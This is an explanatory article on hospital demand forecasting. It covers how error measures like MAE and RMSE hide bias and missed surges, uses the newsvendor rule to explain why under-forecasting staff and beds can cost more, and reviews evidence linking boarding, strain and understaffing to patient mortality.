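# Bias and missed turning points in hospital demand forecasts, and why average error hides them

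## What do hospitals forecast, and how are the forecasts usually scored?

Hospital demand forecasting means estimating how many patients will need care on a future date, so that a hospital can arrange staff and beds before they arrive. The estimates range from the number of people who will come to an emergency department this evening to the number of nurses a health service must train over the next decade. Most come from statistical models that project past counts forward, often using the calendar, the weather or reports of circulating infections as well. Analysts tend to choose between models by average error, the average size of the misses over all dates. This score doesn't show whether a forecast was too low or too high. It also gives little weight to a surge, a period when demand exceeds a stated level such as staffed capacity, because a surge covers only a few of the dates. A model can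 therefore rank well and still have a bias, a systematic tendency to forecast too low or too high. It can also miss turning points, the times when demand changes direction or begins to rise or fall sharply.

### Forecasts and the decisions they feed

Hospitals forecast arrivals, admissions and occupied beds. Arrivals are all the people who come to the emergency department. Admissions include some of these people, as well as patients who come for planned treatment. Occupied beds are those used by admitted patients who have not yet gone home. Occupancy tonight is last night's occupancy plus the day's admissions minus the day's discharges, so an occupancy forecast can be wrong because of errors in predicting admissions or length of stay. Ribeiro, Fan and colleagues reviewed work on both in *Artificial Intelligence in Demand and Capacity Modelling of Healthcare Systems* and found no study that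 had measured how the two errors combine.

Nursing workload depends on more than the number of patients, because some need more attention than others. In *Nurse Staffing Calculation in the Emergency Department*, researchers at the University Hospital Bonn sorted 21,899 emergency patients from 2010 by the 168 hours of the week and the five urgency categories of the Manchester Triage System. For each hour, they multiplied the number of patients in each category by the nursing time such a patient takes, then added the results to get the total nursing time needed. That total determines the number of nurses.

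A forecast's horizon, or how far ahead it looks, depends on how long the decision takes to carry out. According to *Real-time forecasting of emergency department arrivals using prehospital data*, hourly forecasts of arrivals help a department decide when to contact on-call staff. Daily totals are enough for assigning rotas. Forecasts for shorter intervals have larger relative errors, typically about 10% for a day and about 50% for an hour. *An Integrated Forecasting Prototype for Emergency Department Boarding Time* (2026) forecasts boarding time 6 to 24 hours ahead. Boarding time is how long admitted patients wait in the emergency department for a ward bed.

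Nurse rotas require forecasts made further ahead. *Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in an emergency department where managers set the base rota four to six weeks ahead, using a forecast based on little more than the weekday and the time of day. One day before the shift, they forecast again, adding the weather forecast and the number of patients already in the department. If the later forecast implies more nurses than the rota provides, they offer incentive pay to extra "surge" nurses. The later forecast had errors 9% to 11% smaller, depending on the measure, but most of the staffing was already fixed by then.

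In England, a national tool forecasts admissions through accident and emergency (A&E) departments three weeks ahead. It gives separate figures by age, so hospitals can plan for specific needs, such as children's beds, and move resources to planned treatment when emergency demand is low. Fifty health service organisations were using it to plan shifts and bed space by December 2025, according to the UK government's *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks*. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention run FluSight, a collaboration in which teams forecast weekly national and state hospital admissions with confirmed influenza one to four weeks ahead.

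Hospitals use longer forecast horizons for decisions that take longer to carry out. *Forecasting hospital bed occupancy* covers horizons of 30 to 180 days, for planning across a season. For workforce planning, Ribeiro and colleagues match horizons of 24 to 72 hours to shift rosters, one to four weeks to hiring agency staff, and three to ten years to training and expansion. Most of the studies they reviewed used daily to weekly horizons, and only one addressed the longest range.

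### Measures for a single-number forecast

Forecast error is the forecast minus the actual value. For date $t$, with forecast $F_t$ and actual value $A_t$, it is $e_t = F_t - A_t$. A forecast of 10 against a demand of 8 has an error of +2, and a negative error is an under-prediction. The textbook chapter *Error measures* follows this convention, but many forecasters subtract the other way round, so the sign of a published bias means little until one has checked the definition. Over $n$ dates, the usual summaries are these:

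| Measure | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | $\frac{1}{n}\sum e_t$ | The average miss with its sign kept; below zero, the forecasts ran low overall |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | $\frac{1}{n}\sum \lvert e_t \rvert$ | The average size of a miss, in patients or beds |
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum e_t^2}$ | A typical miss in the same units, with large misses counting for more |
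| Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) | $\frac{100}{n}\sum \frac{\lvert e_t \rvert}{A_t}$ | The average miss as a percentage of actual demand; it has no value if demand was zero on any date |

Only the mean error keeps the sign of each error. Errors of +2 and −2 average to zero, so the mean error can be near zero even when the misses are large. The other three measures discard the sign before averaging, and analysts usually use those three to rank models.

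A comparison by Huang, Okonkwo and colleagues (2026), *Machine Learning Versus Traditional Statistical Models for Emergency Department Volume Forecasting*, is typical. They tested five models of daily visits to an emergency department that sees about 85 patients a day. Their main measure was MAE, the average miss "regardless of whether the model over-predicted or under-predicted". SARIMA, a long-established statistical method that projects seasonal patterns forward, missed by an average of 9.60 patients a day. Two machine-learning methods built from decision trees missed by 9.61 and 9.64, and a neural network by 12.01. The neural network also came last on RMSE and MAPE, and the paper recommends SARIMA and the two tree-based methods for staffing decisions. Huang and colleagues did plot the errors over time and saw little sign of systematic bias, but the scores they used to rank the models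 don't show whether forecasts were too high or too low.

The choice of unsigned measure can change how models rank. *On the assessment of the ability of measurements, nowcasts, and forecasts* compares 16 models for emergency admissions. The same two come top by RMSE and by MAE, but three lower down, labelled tbats, Prophet and qreg-1, rank in that order by RMSE and in the reverse order by MAE. Percentage errors are also hard to interpret without knowing the base. In the bed occupancy study, a MAPE of 3.2% to 3.5% corresponds to an MAE of 39 to 43 beds, because the hospital had 1,230 occupied beds on an average day.

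### Measures for a forecast with a range

Many forecasts also include a measure of uncertainty, usually as quantiles. The quantile $q_\tau$ is the value that demand $A$ will stay at or below with probability $\tau$ if the forecast is right, so $P(A \le q_\tau) = \tau$. For example, a 0.9 quantile of 230 admissions means a 90% chance of 230 or fewer. The median is the 0.5 quantile. The Bonn researchers were looking for a quantile when they sought a staffing level that would suffice in 85% of cases.

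Two quantiles make a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. An interval with probability $1-\alpha$ runs from $l = q_{\alpha/2}$ to $u = q_{1-\alpha/2}$. For an 80% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the ends are the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside their intervals. If $k$ of $n$ intervals contained the actual value, coverage is $k/n$, and for 80% intervals it should be near 80%. A handful of dates is not enough to check this. With 100 intervals meant to cover 95% of outcomes, 90 or fewer hits are too few to attribute to chance under the conventional statistical test explained in *Error measures*.

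Coverage alone would reward very wide intervals, so epidemic forecasters prefer a score that also charges for width. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out the weighted interval score (WIS), which starts from a score for one interval:

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-A,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(A-u,\,0)$$

The first term is the width of the interval. The other terms are penalties for an outcome below or above it, and they grow with the distance. The WIS combines $K$ such intervals with the median $m$:

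$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\lvert A-m\rvert + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

A lower weighted interval score (WIS) is better. Suppose a forecast of next week's admissions has a median of 140 and a single 80% interval from 110 to 170, and 190 patients come. The interval is 60 wide, and the outcome lies 20 above it, which adds a penalty of 10 × 20 = 200, so the interval score is 260. The WIS is (25 + 26) / 1.5 = 34. Had exactly 140 patients come, the WIS would have been 4, all of it from the interval's width. Forecasting hubs, which collect forecasts from many teams in one format, apply the same formula to many more intervals. The US COVID-19 hub, for example, asks teams for the median and 11 intervals.

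Bracher and colleagues show why the distance between forecast and outcome matters for hospital beds. They compare two forecasts, with expected values of 60 and 80, when the outcome is 190. The forecast centred on 80 gets the better WIS, 87.8 against 103.9. The lower forecast gets the better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the exact outcome, because it was more spread out. For a hospital that needed 190 beds, the higher forecast would have prompted more preparation.

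When a forecast is a single number with no range, the weighted interval score (WIS) equals the absolute error. Analysts can split the score into parts for interval width, under-prediction and over-prediction, but they normally rank models by the total, averaged over dates and places.

### Testing on unseen dates, and the persistence forecast

A model can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so analysts fit it to one stretch of data and compare its forecasts with a later stretch, the holdout sample. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, points out that if they do this only once, an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor model score best. To avoid this, analysts repeatedly move the starting point forward, forecast the same distance ahead each time, and pool the errors. Huang and colleagues did this for 453 weekly windows, training each model on the preceding 365 days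 before forecasting the next seven. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, warn that rolling tests are prone to leakage, in which information from the test period gets into the training, because the test data of one round become the training data of the next.

An MAE of 10 patients may be good or poor, depending on how hard the series is to forecast. Analysts therefore need a baseline, and the usual one is persistence, which uses the latest observed value as the forecast for every horizon $h$, so $F_{t+h} = A_t$. Persistence needs no fitting and can be hard to beat. If each change in demand were unpredictable and changes averaged zero, no method could do better, as Hewamalage and colleagues explain. On series close to this condition, complex models mostly lag behind the actual values much as persistence does, and are often a few per cent more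 accurate.

The hubs' baseline forecast is the latest observed value with a range around it. The baseline in *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* holds influenza admissions fixed at the current value. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a study of West Nile virus that uses the hubs' baseline, describes the full method. The median is the latest observation, and the other quantiles come from past weekly changes, mirrored so that rises and falls are equally likely. Relative WIS compares a model's WIS with the baseline's, and a value below 1 means that the model did better. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, found that only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23.

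*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* recommends that researchers include a benchmark and justify their choice. Hospital studies are less consistent about this. Huang and colleagues compared five models, but none was a persistence forecast, so their results do not show how much any model improved on repeating recent counts. NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions* describes the national tool as about twice as accurate as a baseline model, but does not identify the baseline or the accuracy measure.

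### Ten weeks of admissions

An invented example shows how the measures behave when demand rises and falls. Weekly admissions start at 100, climb to 240 in the sixth week and drop back to 110. The persistence forecast predicts that each week will have the same number of admissions as the week before, and the week before the first also had 100. Two other forecasts rise and fall exactly as admissions do, but one is always 27 too low and the other always 27 too high.

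| Week | Actual | Persistence | Error of persistence | Always 27 too low | Always 27 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 73 | 127 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 73 | 127 |
| 3 | 110 | 100 | −10 | 83 | 137 |
| 4 | 140 | 110 | −30 | 113 | 167 |
| 5 | 190 | 140 | −50 | 163 | 217 |
| 6 | 240 | 190 | −50 | 213 | 267 |
| 7 | 230 | 240 | +10 | 203 | 257 |
| 8 | 180 | 230 | +50 | 153 | 207 |
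| 9 | 130 | 180 | +50 | 103 | 157 |
| 10 | 110 | 130 | +20 | 83 | 137 |

The absolute errors of the persistence forecast add up to 270 over ten weeks, so its MAE is 27. The other two forecasts miss by 27 every week, so their MAE is also 27. Since all three forecasts give a single number each week with no range, their average WIS is 27 as well.

| | Persistence | Always 27 too low | Always 27 too high |
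|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| RMSE | 33.9 | 27 | 27 |
| MAPE | 16.6% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Mean error | −1 | −27 | +27 |

Persistence ranks last by RMSE and first by MAPE, but neither measure distinguishes the low forecast from the high one. The mean error does, yet for persistence it is only −1, because a shortfall of 140 admissions while demand was growing nearly cancels an excess of 130 afterwards. All three forecasts have the same MAE, although a hospital would have had a quite different winter depending on which one it planned by.

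## Why can too low a forecast cost more than too high a one?

In the ten-week example, a hospital using the forecast set 27 admissions too low would have been short of nurses and beds all winter, while one using the forecast set 27 too high would have paid for nurses and beds it did not use. The two forecasts have the same MAE, but they are equally good only if being one nurse short is as bad as having one too many. Operations researchers handle unequal costs with the newsvendor rule, named after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's copies before knowing how many customers will come.

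### The newsvendor rule

Let $s$ be the number of nurses on the roster and $D$ the number that patients turn out to need. Each missing nurse costs $C_u$ and each spare nurse costs $C_o$, so the expected cost is:

$$C(s) = C_u\,E[\max(D-s,\,0)] + C_o\,E[\max(s-D,\,0)]$$

To find the cheapest roster, consider adding one more nurse. Write $F(s)$ for the probability that demand is $s$ or less. With probability $1-F(s)$ the ward needs the extra nurse, who saves $C_u$. With probability $F(s)$ the extra nurse is idle and costs $C_o$. Adding nurses pays for as long as the expected saving exceeds the expected waste, and the two are equal when:

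$$F(s^*) = \frac{C_u}{C_u + C_o}$$

The quantile of demand that a hospital should staff for is called the critical fractile. It equals the cost of being one nurse short divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of having one nurse too many. If the two costs are equal, the fractile is 0.5, and the hospital should staff for median demand. If a missing nurse costs nine times as much as a spare one, it should staff for the 0.9 quantile.

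Suppose the number of nurses needed on a shift follows a normal distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 3, and a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus of the same size. The critical fractile is 3/(3+1) = 0.75, so the target is the staffing level that covers the need on 75% of shifts. That level is 0.674 standard deviations above the mean, which is 20 + 0.674 × 3, or about 22 nurses, and the chance of a shortage is 25%. If the forecast wrongly puts the mean at 18, the same rule gives a roster of 20, and the chance of a shortage rises to about 50%.

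In this table, a spare nurse costs 1 and a missing nurse costs 3, so the expected cost depends heavily on whether the forecast is too high or too low.

| What the hospital rosters | Forecast 2 too low | Forecast correct | Forecast 2 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast mean | 18 nurses, cost 7.8 | 20 nurses, cost 4.8 | 22 nurses, cost 3.8 |
| The forecast 0.75 quantile | 20 nurses, cost 4.8 | 22 nurses, cost 3.8 | 24 nurses, cost 4.5 |

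If a hospital staffs to the forecast mean, the low forecast costs it twice as much as the high one. The high forecast even costs it less than a correct one, because the error adds a safety margin that the roster lacked. A hospital that already staffs to the 0.75 quantile loses about the same from a small error in either direction. With larger errors, low forecasts again cost more, so that a forecast 4 too low costs this hospital 7.8 and one 4 too high costs it 6.1. Analysts can also score forecasts with pinball loss, which likewise penalizes errors in one direction more than the other.

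The rule requires knowing the whole distribution of demand, which hospitals seldom do. *Nurse staffing under demand uncertainty* therefore uses a few summary statistics of demand, again with unequal costs, to set permanent staffing for surgical and intensive care units in Chicago and Augusta, Georgia.

### What a missing nurse costs in wages

If wages were the only cost, hospitals would often do better to staff low. *Developing Data-Driven 24/7 Nurse Staffing and Shift Scheduling Plans* (Singla, Lei and Mehrotra, 2026), a teaching case about a fictional Illinois hospital, assumes that an agency nurse costs about 30% more than a regular one. If agency nurses were always available and just as good, a missing regular nurse would cost the hospital only an extra 0.3 of a regular wage, while a spare one would waste a whole wage. The critical fractile would be 0.3/1.3 = 0.23, and the ward in the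 example would roster about 18 nurses and use agency nurses to cover any shortfall.

A hospital may be unable to find cover when its forecast is too low. *Costs and consequences of using average demand to plan baseline nurse staffing* notes that hospitals may have few chances to redeploy staff, offer overtime or hire temporary nurses at short notice. Agency nurses also appear to be less effective. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* (Saville, Jones and colleagues, 2025) uses records from four English hospital trusts to estimate that filling a gap with agency staff saves 62% fewer lives than filling it with permanent staff.

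When too few nurses are scheduled for a shift, some of them may also stay away. *Nursevendor Problem* finds that absences in the emergency department of a large urban hospital are consistent with nurses avoiding shifts on which they expect a heavy workload. If so, a forecast that is too low leaves the shift short by more nurses than the forecast error alone would.

### Why the last few beds matter most

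Beds add another asymmetry, because the chance of finding none free rises faster and faster as a ward fills. The Erlang loss formula, which engineers first used to decide how many telephone lines an exchange needed, gives that chance for a ward with $c$ beds:

$$B = \frac{a^c/c!}{\sum_{k=0}^{c} a^k/k!}$$

The load $a$ is the number of arrivals per day multiplied by the average stay in days. It equals the average number of patients who would be in hospital if beds were unlimited. For a ward of 30 beds with an average stay of five days, the formula gives these results:

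| Average load | Arrivals that find no bed | Patients without a bed in 30 days | Average occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 2.5% | 3 | 73% |
| 25 | 5.3% | 8 | 79% |
| 27.5 | 9.0% | 15 | 83% |

If a hospital plans for a load of 25 and gets 27.5, about seven more patients each month go without a bed than it expected, while a load of 22.5 leaves about five fewer without one. Forecasting too low therefore changes the number of patients without a bed more than forecasting too high by the same amount, even before assigning a cost to each missing bed.

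The formula holds if patients arrive independently at a constant average rate, any bed suits any patient, crowding doesn't change how long people stay, and a patient who finds no bed goes elsewhere. Most hospital patients wait instead, and queues grow even more steeply than refusals as demand rises. In the simplest textbook queue, with one server that is busy for a share $\rho$ of the time, the average number of people waiting or being served is $\rho/(1-\rho)$, which is 2.3 at 70%, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. A ward with many beds has shorter queues than a single server at the same occupancy, but they also grow faster as the ward fills.

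Many planners try to keep average occupancy below 85% to stay off the steep part of the curve. Bain and colleagues object that no single figure can be safe everywhere, and the Erlang formula supports their objection. If the load is 83% of the number of beds, about 14% of arrivals find no bed in a unit of 10, 5% in a unit of 30, and under 1% in a unit of 100. Small units need proportionally more spare beds because chance variation is larger relative to their size.

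Changing demand is another problem for the 85% rule. Akbari-Moghaddam, Down and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Bed Capacity Planning Using $M_t/G_t/\infty$ Queueing Models*, studied five neonatal intensive care units in Calgary from 2016 to 2023. Newborns who need intensive care can't wait, so the researchers modelled each unit as if it admitted everyone. They estimated each day's occupancy by adding up past admissions, each weighted by the probability that the infant was still there, and compared it with the number of beds. Daily occupancy often exceeded 100% even when the long-run average met its target. Planners can control that risk directly by choosing enough beds to keep the probability of overflow acceptably low, but this leaves more beds empty on ordinary days.

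### What happens to patients who wait for a bed

When no ward bed is free, admitted patients usually wait in the emergency department. There is extensive evidence that this harms them, but most of it is observational.

In the largest study of admitted patients in England, Jones and colleagues (2022) analysed 5.2 million people from every major emergency department. The emergency medicine blog St Emlyn's reports in *Corridor care and boarding harm* (2026) that 30-day mortality began to rise after five hours in the department, with one additional death for every 72 patients who waited 8 to 12 hours. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) analysed 6.7 million people, including those who went home, in *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025). The odds of death were 1.6 times as high after six hours as after two, and 2.1 times as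 high after twelve. The overall risk was small, with 1.3% of all the patients dying within 30 days of leaving.

Both studies measured total time in the department, which includes useful treatment. Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026), in *Medical patient boarding in the emergency department as a source of crowding*, isolated the wait for a bed, known as boarding, using 49,034 medical admissions at three English departments. Each additional four hours of boarding was associated with 8.4% higher odds of death within 30 days and 8.6 more hours on the ward afterwards. In a typical 25-bed department, five more boarders were also associated with other patients waiting 52 minutes longer for an ambulance on Category 3 calls, which are urgent but not immediately life-threatening.

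If a bed shortage lengthens ward stays, the longer stays take up beds and make the shortage worse. In an article about the study, Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026) describe a hospital that admits 33 medical patients a day and estimate that the average patient spends an extra 13.3 hours on the ward. If boarding really causes that delay, the extra stays fill about 18 beds at any time (33 × 13.3 / 24). A forecast that is too low for a week could then leave a hospital short of beds for longer than a week.

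It is harder to show that boarding causes these outcomes. Patients with complicated illnesses can take longer to assess and place, which would make waiting look more dangerous than it is. *Rapid transfer to specialist orthopaedic ward reduces mortality in hip fracture patients* finds 44% higher mortality when transfer was delayed beyond four hours, but the delayed patients also had more illnesses besides the fracture and scored lower on a test of mental function. The researchers adjusted for both differences, though these adjustments cannot fully account for how ill each patient was.

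Differences in how sick patients are can also hide the harm from delays, because staff move the sickest people first. In *Intensive care unit admission from the emergency department*, patients who reached intensive care within four hours died more often than those who took longer, but the difference disappeared after adjustment. The same problem affects pooled studies. In *Emergency Department Boarding and Mortality*, Altamura, Nurchis and colleagues (2026) combined 20 studies and found that 10.2% of patients who didn't board died in hospital, compared with 4.4% in the group with a one-hour threshold and 21.8% in the 12-hour group. The 12-hour figure fell to 3.9% when they left out one Indian study. They conclude that the pooled figures don't establish a threshold or a causal effect.

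Better evidence that long waits raise mortality comes from a policy that shortened them. Hospitals in England had strong incentives to deal with emergency patients within four hours, and many patients left just before the limit. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) estimated the target's effects by comparing actual waits with the smoother pattern expected without a target. Affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department, and their mortality fell by 14%. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, but Gruber and colleagues attributed the lower mortality to shorter waits because of how the results varied with severity and crowding.

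*The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, from the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), reports that the target reduced deaths within a year of the visit from 9% to 8.7% of affected patients, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. This is good evidence that speeding up emergency care can save lives. It doesn't confirm the larger estimates for long waits, such as the 15,860 deaths in 2025 that the Royal College of Emergency Medicine derived from the results of Jones and colleagues.

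### Surges and mortality

In *Association between caseload surge and COVID-19 survival in 558 U.S. hospitals*, Kadri, Sun and colleagues (2021) compared hospitals under very different degrees of strain, using data on 144,116 COVID-19 inpatients admitted from March to August 2020. They measured strain with a surge index, calculated for each hospital every month. The index counts a ward patient as 1, a patient in intensive care or on non-invasive breathing support as 2, and a patient on a ventilator as 5, then multiplies the total by 10 and divides it by the number of beds before the pandemic. A 200-bed hospital with 40 patients in the first group, 10 in the second and 4 in the third would score (40 + 20 + 20) × 10 / 200 = 4.

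Kadri and colleagues then compared the odds of death, adjusted for patients' risk, with those in the less strained half of hospital-months:

| Surge index percentile | Adjusted odds of death, relative to below the 50th |
|---|---|
| 50th to 75th | 1.11 |
| 75th to 90th | 1.24 |
| 90th to 95th | 1.42 |
| 95th to 99th | 1.59 |
| Above 99th | 2.00 |

In these figures, the odds seem to rise gradually as occupancy increases, then more steeply near the highest levels. Some accounts of hospital strain instead describe a tipping point, a level of occupancy beyond which care suddenly becomes unsafe. But the odds were already higher in months only moderately busier than the median, so a forecast error could matter well before a hospital was full.

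The top tenth of hospital-months on the surge index included 54% of the patients, but an average over hospital-months would give those months only 10% of the weight. Averaging forecast error over dates underweights surges in the same way.

Kadri and colleagues estimated that strain may have accounted for 5,868 deaths, or 23% of the total. They named residual confounding as the study's limitation. The link between strain and deaths was stronger from June to August than in the spring, although treatment had improved. In a later study of 223,380 patients at 620 US hospitals during the 2021 delta wave, researchers attributed about 7,375 deaths, one in five, to strain, according to ACP Hospitalist's *One in five COVID-19 deaths during delta wave…* (2024). The link was similar in large and small hospitals and persisted when the researchers counted only patients on ventilators at admission.

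Canadian results are more reassuring about patients without COVID-19. McAlister, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions*, applied the same index in Alberta and Ontario. As COVID-19 caseloads rose, adjusted mortality increased for people with COVID-19, but not for people with heart failure, stroke or three other common groups of conditions. This may be partly because the patients without COVID-19 who were admitted at the busiest times were younger and had fewer other illnesses. The data cover only people who were admitted, so they would not show harm to those who stayed at home. The paper also cites a review of pre-pandemic research, in which 18 of 30 observational studies found higher mortality when hospitals were under strain.

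### Understaffed wards and the critical fractile

A low forecast can leave a ward with too few nurses even when it has enough beds. Saville and colleagues linked rosters to 626,313 admissions on 185 English wards. They counted a day as understaffed if nursing hours per patient fell below the ward's average. This happens when more patients arrive than the roster allowed for or when nurses are absent. Each understaffed day in the first five days of a stay was associated with an 8% higher hazard of death (the risk at any given moment). For shortages of nursing support workers, the increase was 7%.

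Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026), in *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay*, found a smaller difference on 82 Japanese wards. They matched 28,846 patients who received care when staffing was below the ward's usual level with similar patients who did not. In the understaffed group 3.1% died, compared with 2.8% in the other. The difference came from understaffing on day shifts, while evening and night understaffing had no significant link with mortality. Matching can balance only recorded characteristics, and a randomised trial of understaffing would be unethical. An earlier review, *The association between multi-disciplinary staffing levels and mortality in acute hospitals*, reports that 7 of 12 studies linked more registered nurses to lower mortality, typically with small effects.

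These estimates give a rough value for the critical fractile. Saville and colleagues calculate that ending understaffing would cost £2,778 in staff for each quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained, a QALY being a year of life weighted by its quality. They compare this with a threshold of £10,000 per QALY. If a QALY is worth that much, each £1 spent on filling a shortage buys health worth £3.60. When a nurse is missing, patients therefore lose health worth 3.6 times a nurse's wage and the hospital saves one wage, for a net loss of 2.6 wages. A spare nurse wastes one wage. The critical fractile is 2.6/(2.6 + 1) = 0.72, close to the 0.75 in the example and far above the 0.23 calculated from wages alone.

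The result depends on how much of the link between understaffing and deaths is causal. If only half of the estimated benefit is causal, £1 buys health worth £1.80, and the fractile drops to 0.44, slightly below the median. If the health service values a QALY at £20,000, the lower end of the range that the IFS calls routine for NHS funding decisions, the fractile is 0.86 with the full benefit and 0.72 with half of it. The calculation also assumes that harm rises in proportion to the shortage, although being five nurses short is probably more than five times as harmful as being one short. The case for staffing above the median is therefore good but conditional, and each hospital has to make it with its own costs.

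### How long a hospital takes to respond

A shortage costs little if a hospital can correct it at once, but few corrections are that quick. In the staffing trial by Hu and colleagues, managers set most of the rota weeks ahead. Singla and colleagues note that managers find it hard to change assignments once a shift has started. The duty rules they give as an example also require at least 12 hours between a nurse's shifts, so a nurse who has just gone home can't fill tonight's gap.

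Parker, Ganjkhanloo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Optimal Hospital Capacity Management During Demand Surges* that cost, staffing and regulation often prevent hospitals from adding beds as the need arises. Hospitals instead take capacity from other services, which takes time to set up, or transfer patients elsewhere. Postponing an operation also takes time to help, because it frees only the bed that patient would have used, and not until the planned day of surgery.

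In the ten-week example, suppose a hospital starts preparing an extra ward when weekly admissions pass 150. That happens in week 5, with 190 admissions. If preparation takes one week, the ward opens in week 6, at the peak. If it takes three weeks, the ward opens in week 8, when admissions have fallen to 180, and they drop to 130 the week after. The hospital is then short of capacity while admissions rise and has idle capacity as they fall. To have the ward ready by week 5 with three weeks of preparation, managers would have needed to predict the rise in week 2, when admissions were still at 100.

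Acting early can require only small changes. Parker and colleagues applied their planning model retrospectively to a hospital system at the height of the pandemic. They estimated that 32 well-chosen transfers over 63 days, together with better allocation of beds, could have cut the need for surge capacity by nearly 90%. Once a backlog has formed, it can take weeks to clear. Howlett and colleagues calculated that a hospital with 20 patients boarding would need about three weeks if it admitted one extra patient a day.

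A surplus of staff or beds is often easier to correct than a shortage. Managers can send a spare nurse to another ward or give an unused bed to a patient from the waiting list. The less notice these changes need, the less the hospital loses when a forecast is too high.

### When a high forecast costs more

Some surpluses can't be undone, however. A hospital may have to pay an agency nurse's full fee for a confirmed shift whether or not patients come. Singla and colleagues suggest buying agency cover in four-hour blocks, which limits the waste but doesn't remove it. Beyond the critical fractile, money spent on another nurse also does less good on average than it would elsewhere.

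If a hospital cancels operations to prepare for a wave that doesn't come, patients wait longer in pain or with a worsening condition, and the unused operating theatre hours are lost. Counting only wages understates the cost of an empty bed that a surgical patient could have used, so $C_o$ should also include the harm of the delay. For urgent cancer surgery, that harm may be as large as the harm of a shortage.

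Where staff can work late and equipment is expensive, a forecast that is too high can instead cost more than one that is too low by the same amount. *A discrete event simulation approach for reserving capacity for emergency patients* applies the newsvendor rule to a radiology department that must decide how many appointment slots to keep for emergencies. The department's managers would rather pay overtime than leave scanners idle, so the model sets the cost of an idle slot at twice that of an overtime slot. This gives a critical fractile of 1/(1+2) = 0.33. If emergency demand follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for random arrivals, with a mean of 20, the department should reserve 18 slots.

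$C_u$ is also lower when work can wait. In the teaching case, staff may meet one hour's demand up to an hour late as long as urgent patients come first. A quiet shift might also lower $C_u$, if the Japanese finding about evenings and nights holds elsewhere. A hospital may therefore need different fractiles for different services and times of day.

Frequent surpluses can also make planners distrust the forecast. With a critical fractile of 0.75, a calibrated roster has at least as many nurses as it needs on three shifts out of four. A manager who sees this every week may conclude that the forecast is too high and start trimming it, which removes the margin needed in a surge. The opposite mistake is to add the margin twice. If forecasters raise their figures to be safe and managers then staff to the 0.75 quantile of the raised forecast, the ward in the example gets 24 nurses instead of 22,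 and its cost rises from 3.8 to 4.5. Forecasters can avoid both problems by publishing an unbiased distribution and leaving the margin to the staffing decision, where managers can see what it costs.

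## How can the model with the lowest average error be one that under-predicts?

The model with the lowest average error may still be biased, and managers need an unbiased forecast if they are to set the safety margin themselves. MAE and RMSE ignore the sign of an error, so a model that usually forecasts too low can beat one that is right on average if its errors vary less. Occasional very busy weeks make under-prediction more likely, because the forecast with the smallest MAE or MAPE is then usually below mean demand.

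### Bias and variance

The mean squared error (MSE), whose square root is RMSE, equals the squared bias plus the variance of the errors. To see why, write each error as the mean error $\bar e$ plus a deviation from it, then square and average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum e_t^2 = \bar e^{\,2} + \frac{1}{n}\sum (e_t-\bar e)^2$$

The cross term disappears because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

Suppose one model of daily arrivals is right on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 10 patients. Another predicts 5 patients too few on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 6. The unbiased model has an MSE of 10² = 100, and the biased one has an MSE of 5² + 6² = 61. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the biased model also has the lower MAE, 6.4 against 8.0, but it under-predicts on 80% of days, compared with 50% for the unbiased model.

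A model can make its errors steadier by reacting less to recent changes. Suppose admissions will rise by 20 next week, and a model's estimates of the rise are right on average but have a standard deviation of 20. Using each estimate in full gives an MSE of 400. Halving every estimate creates a bias of −10 and cuts the standard deviation to 10, so the MSE falls to 100 + 100 = 200, but the forecasts are now 10 too low on average while demand grows. If the model also halves its estimates of falls, its forecasts are too high on average while demand declines, and the mean error over the whole rise and fall may be close to zero.

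### The forecast that each measure rewards

An analyst who knew the exact probabilities of future demand would still need a different forecast to score best on each measure. Suppose a hospital is equally likely to have 40, 60 or 130 emergency admissions next week. The table gives the expected scores of four forecasts.

| Forecast | Mean error | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −36.7 | 53.2 | 36.7 | **34.2%** |
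| 60 (the median) | −16.7 | 42.0 | **30.0** | 34.6% |
| 76.7 (the mean) | 0 | **38.6** | 35.6 | 53.5% |
| 130 | +53.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 113.9% |

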